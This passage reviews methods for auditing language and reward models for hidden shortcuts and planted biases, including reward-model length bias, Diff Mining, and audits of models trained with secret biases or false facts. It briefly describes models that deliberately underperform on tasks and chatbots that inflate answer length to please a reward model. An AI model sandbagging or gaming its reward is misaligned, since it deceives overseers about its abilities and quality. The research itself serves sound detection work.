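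In *UNMASK*, a graduate-level reviewer read 100 accepted edits and judged that 98 had removed the pattern and 94 had kept the correct label. Of the 50 edits to sentence pairs, 45 kept the correct label. The other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into something weaker.

If 10% of edits changed the correct label and each lowered the classifier's probability by 80 percentage points, the average would fall by 8 points, as much as it fell for negation, even if the classifier used no shortcut. But such errors are unlikely to explain the results for the three patterns that only BERT uses. RoBERTa's probabilities hardly changed on the same edited sentences, and because it is the more accurate classifier, it should detect a change of meaning at least as well as BERT.

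Another approach is to measure what all rewrites have in common. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had answers made longer and shorter to find out how a reward model represents length. They did the same for properties such as confidence and flattery. Their method includes a separate term for changes shared by all the rewrites, so that it doesn't count traces of rewriting as length. According to He and colleagues, an earlier method rewrites answers twice for a similar purpose. If the second rewrite restores the original property, an auditor can compare two rewritten texts instead of a rewritten text with an original.

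Liu and colleagues then changed the reward model instead of the answers, adjusting its last layer to depend less on properties such as length. They trained a small chatbot with each version of the model, RM-Mistral-7B. The chatbot's answers averaged 274 words before training. With the original reward model, they grew to 331 words, while a language model's quality rating barely rose, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. With the adjusted model, they grew to only 285 words, and the rating rose to 4.53. This fits the view that the original model rewarded length itself. But the adjustment could reduce several preferences at once, so the preference for length may not explain the whole difference. A second chatbot's answers were also shorter with the adjusted model, at about the same quality.

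### Audits with a known answer

Edits can test only the causes that researchers already suspect. To measure how many causes an audit misses, researchers need a system with known biases, so they plant some. Christian and colleagues did this when they trained a version of Gemma to give ten particular answers. It was an easy test because their ranking covered every possible one-word answer.

Marks and colleagues (2025) set a harder test, asking teams of auditors to uncover 52 hidden reward-model biases. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of researchers' time, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026).

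*Diff Mining* is itself a top-k method. It runs a language model and a fine-tuned version of that model on the same ordinary text, lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, and keeps the tokens that appear on these lists most often. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. That could save an auditor a lot of time, but the pass missed the rest. Using text in more languages revealed further behaviors, because some appear only when the user writes in a certain language.

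Such a score estimates an audit method's recall, with the usual sampling uncertainty. If a method found 17 of 52 planted biases, the 95% interval for its recall on biases of that kind would be about 20% to 47%.

Existing labels can sometimes replace planted biases. Ravuru and Srivastava also looked for shortcuts in online comments where people had marked mentions of eight identity groups. Their ten patterns covered six of the eight, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler method, which listed the ten single words most strongly associated with toxic comments, returned only insults and so missed all eight groups.

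An auditor needs to know a method's false alarm rate as well as its recall, because a method that flagged everything would find every planted bias. Measuring false alarms requires some models with nothing planted in them. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise with five models, of which two deliberately did badly on certain tasks and three were normal. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

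A finding that isn't on the list of planted biases can still be real. One model in *Diff Mining* had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in computer code. The method found groups of tokens for both subjects. It also found another group made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the artificial training documents. Someone who checked the results against only the two intended subjects would have counted this group as a false alarm.

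Planted biases may also be easier to find than natural ones. Training on a single narrow subject leaves strong traces, and earlier work found that mixing in ordinary text makes the subject harder to detect. Kocher and colleagues therefore tested mixtures with up to twice as much ordinary text as planted material, and their method still did better than the earlier method. Biases that arise by accident in a large preference dataset may be more diluted than the planted ones in these mixtures. A method that misses obvious planted biases will probably miss subtler natural ones too, but finding every planted bias doesn't guarantee that a method will find natural ones.
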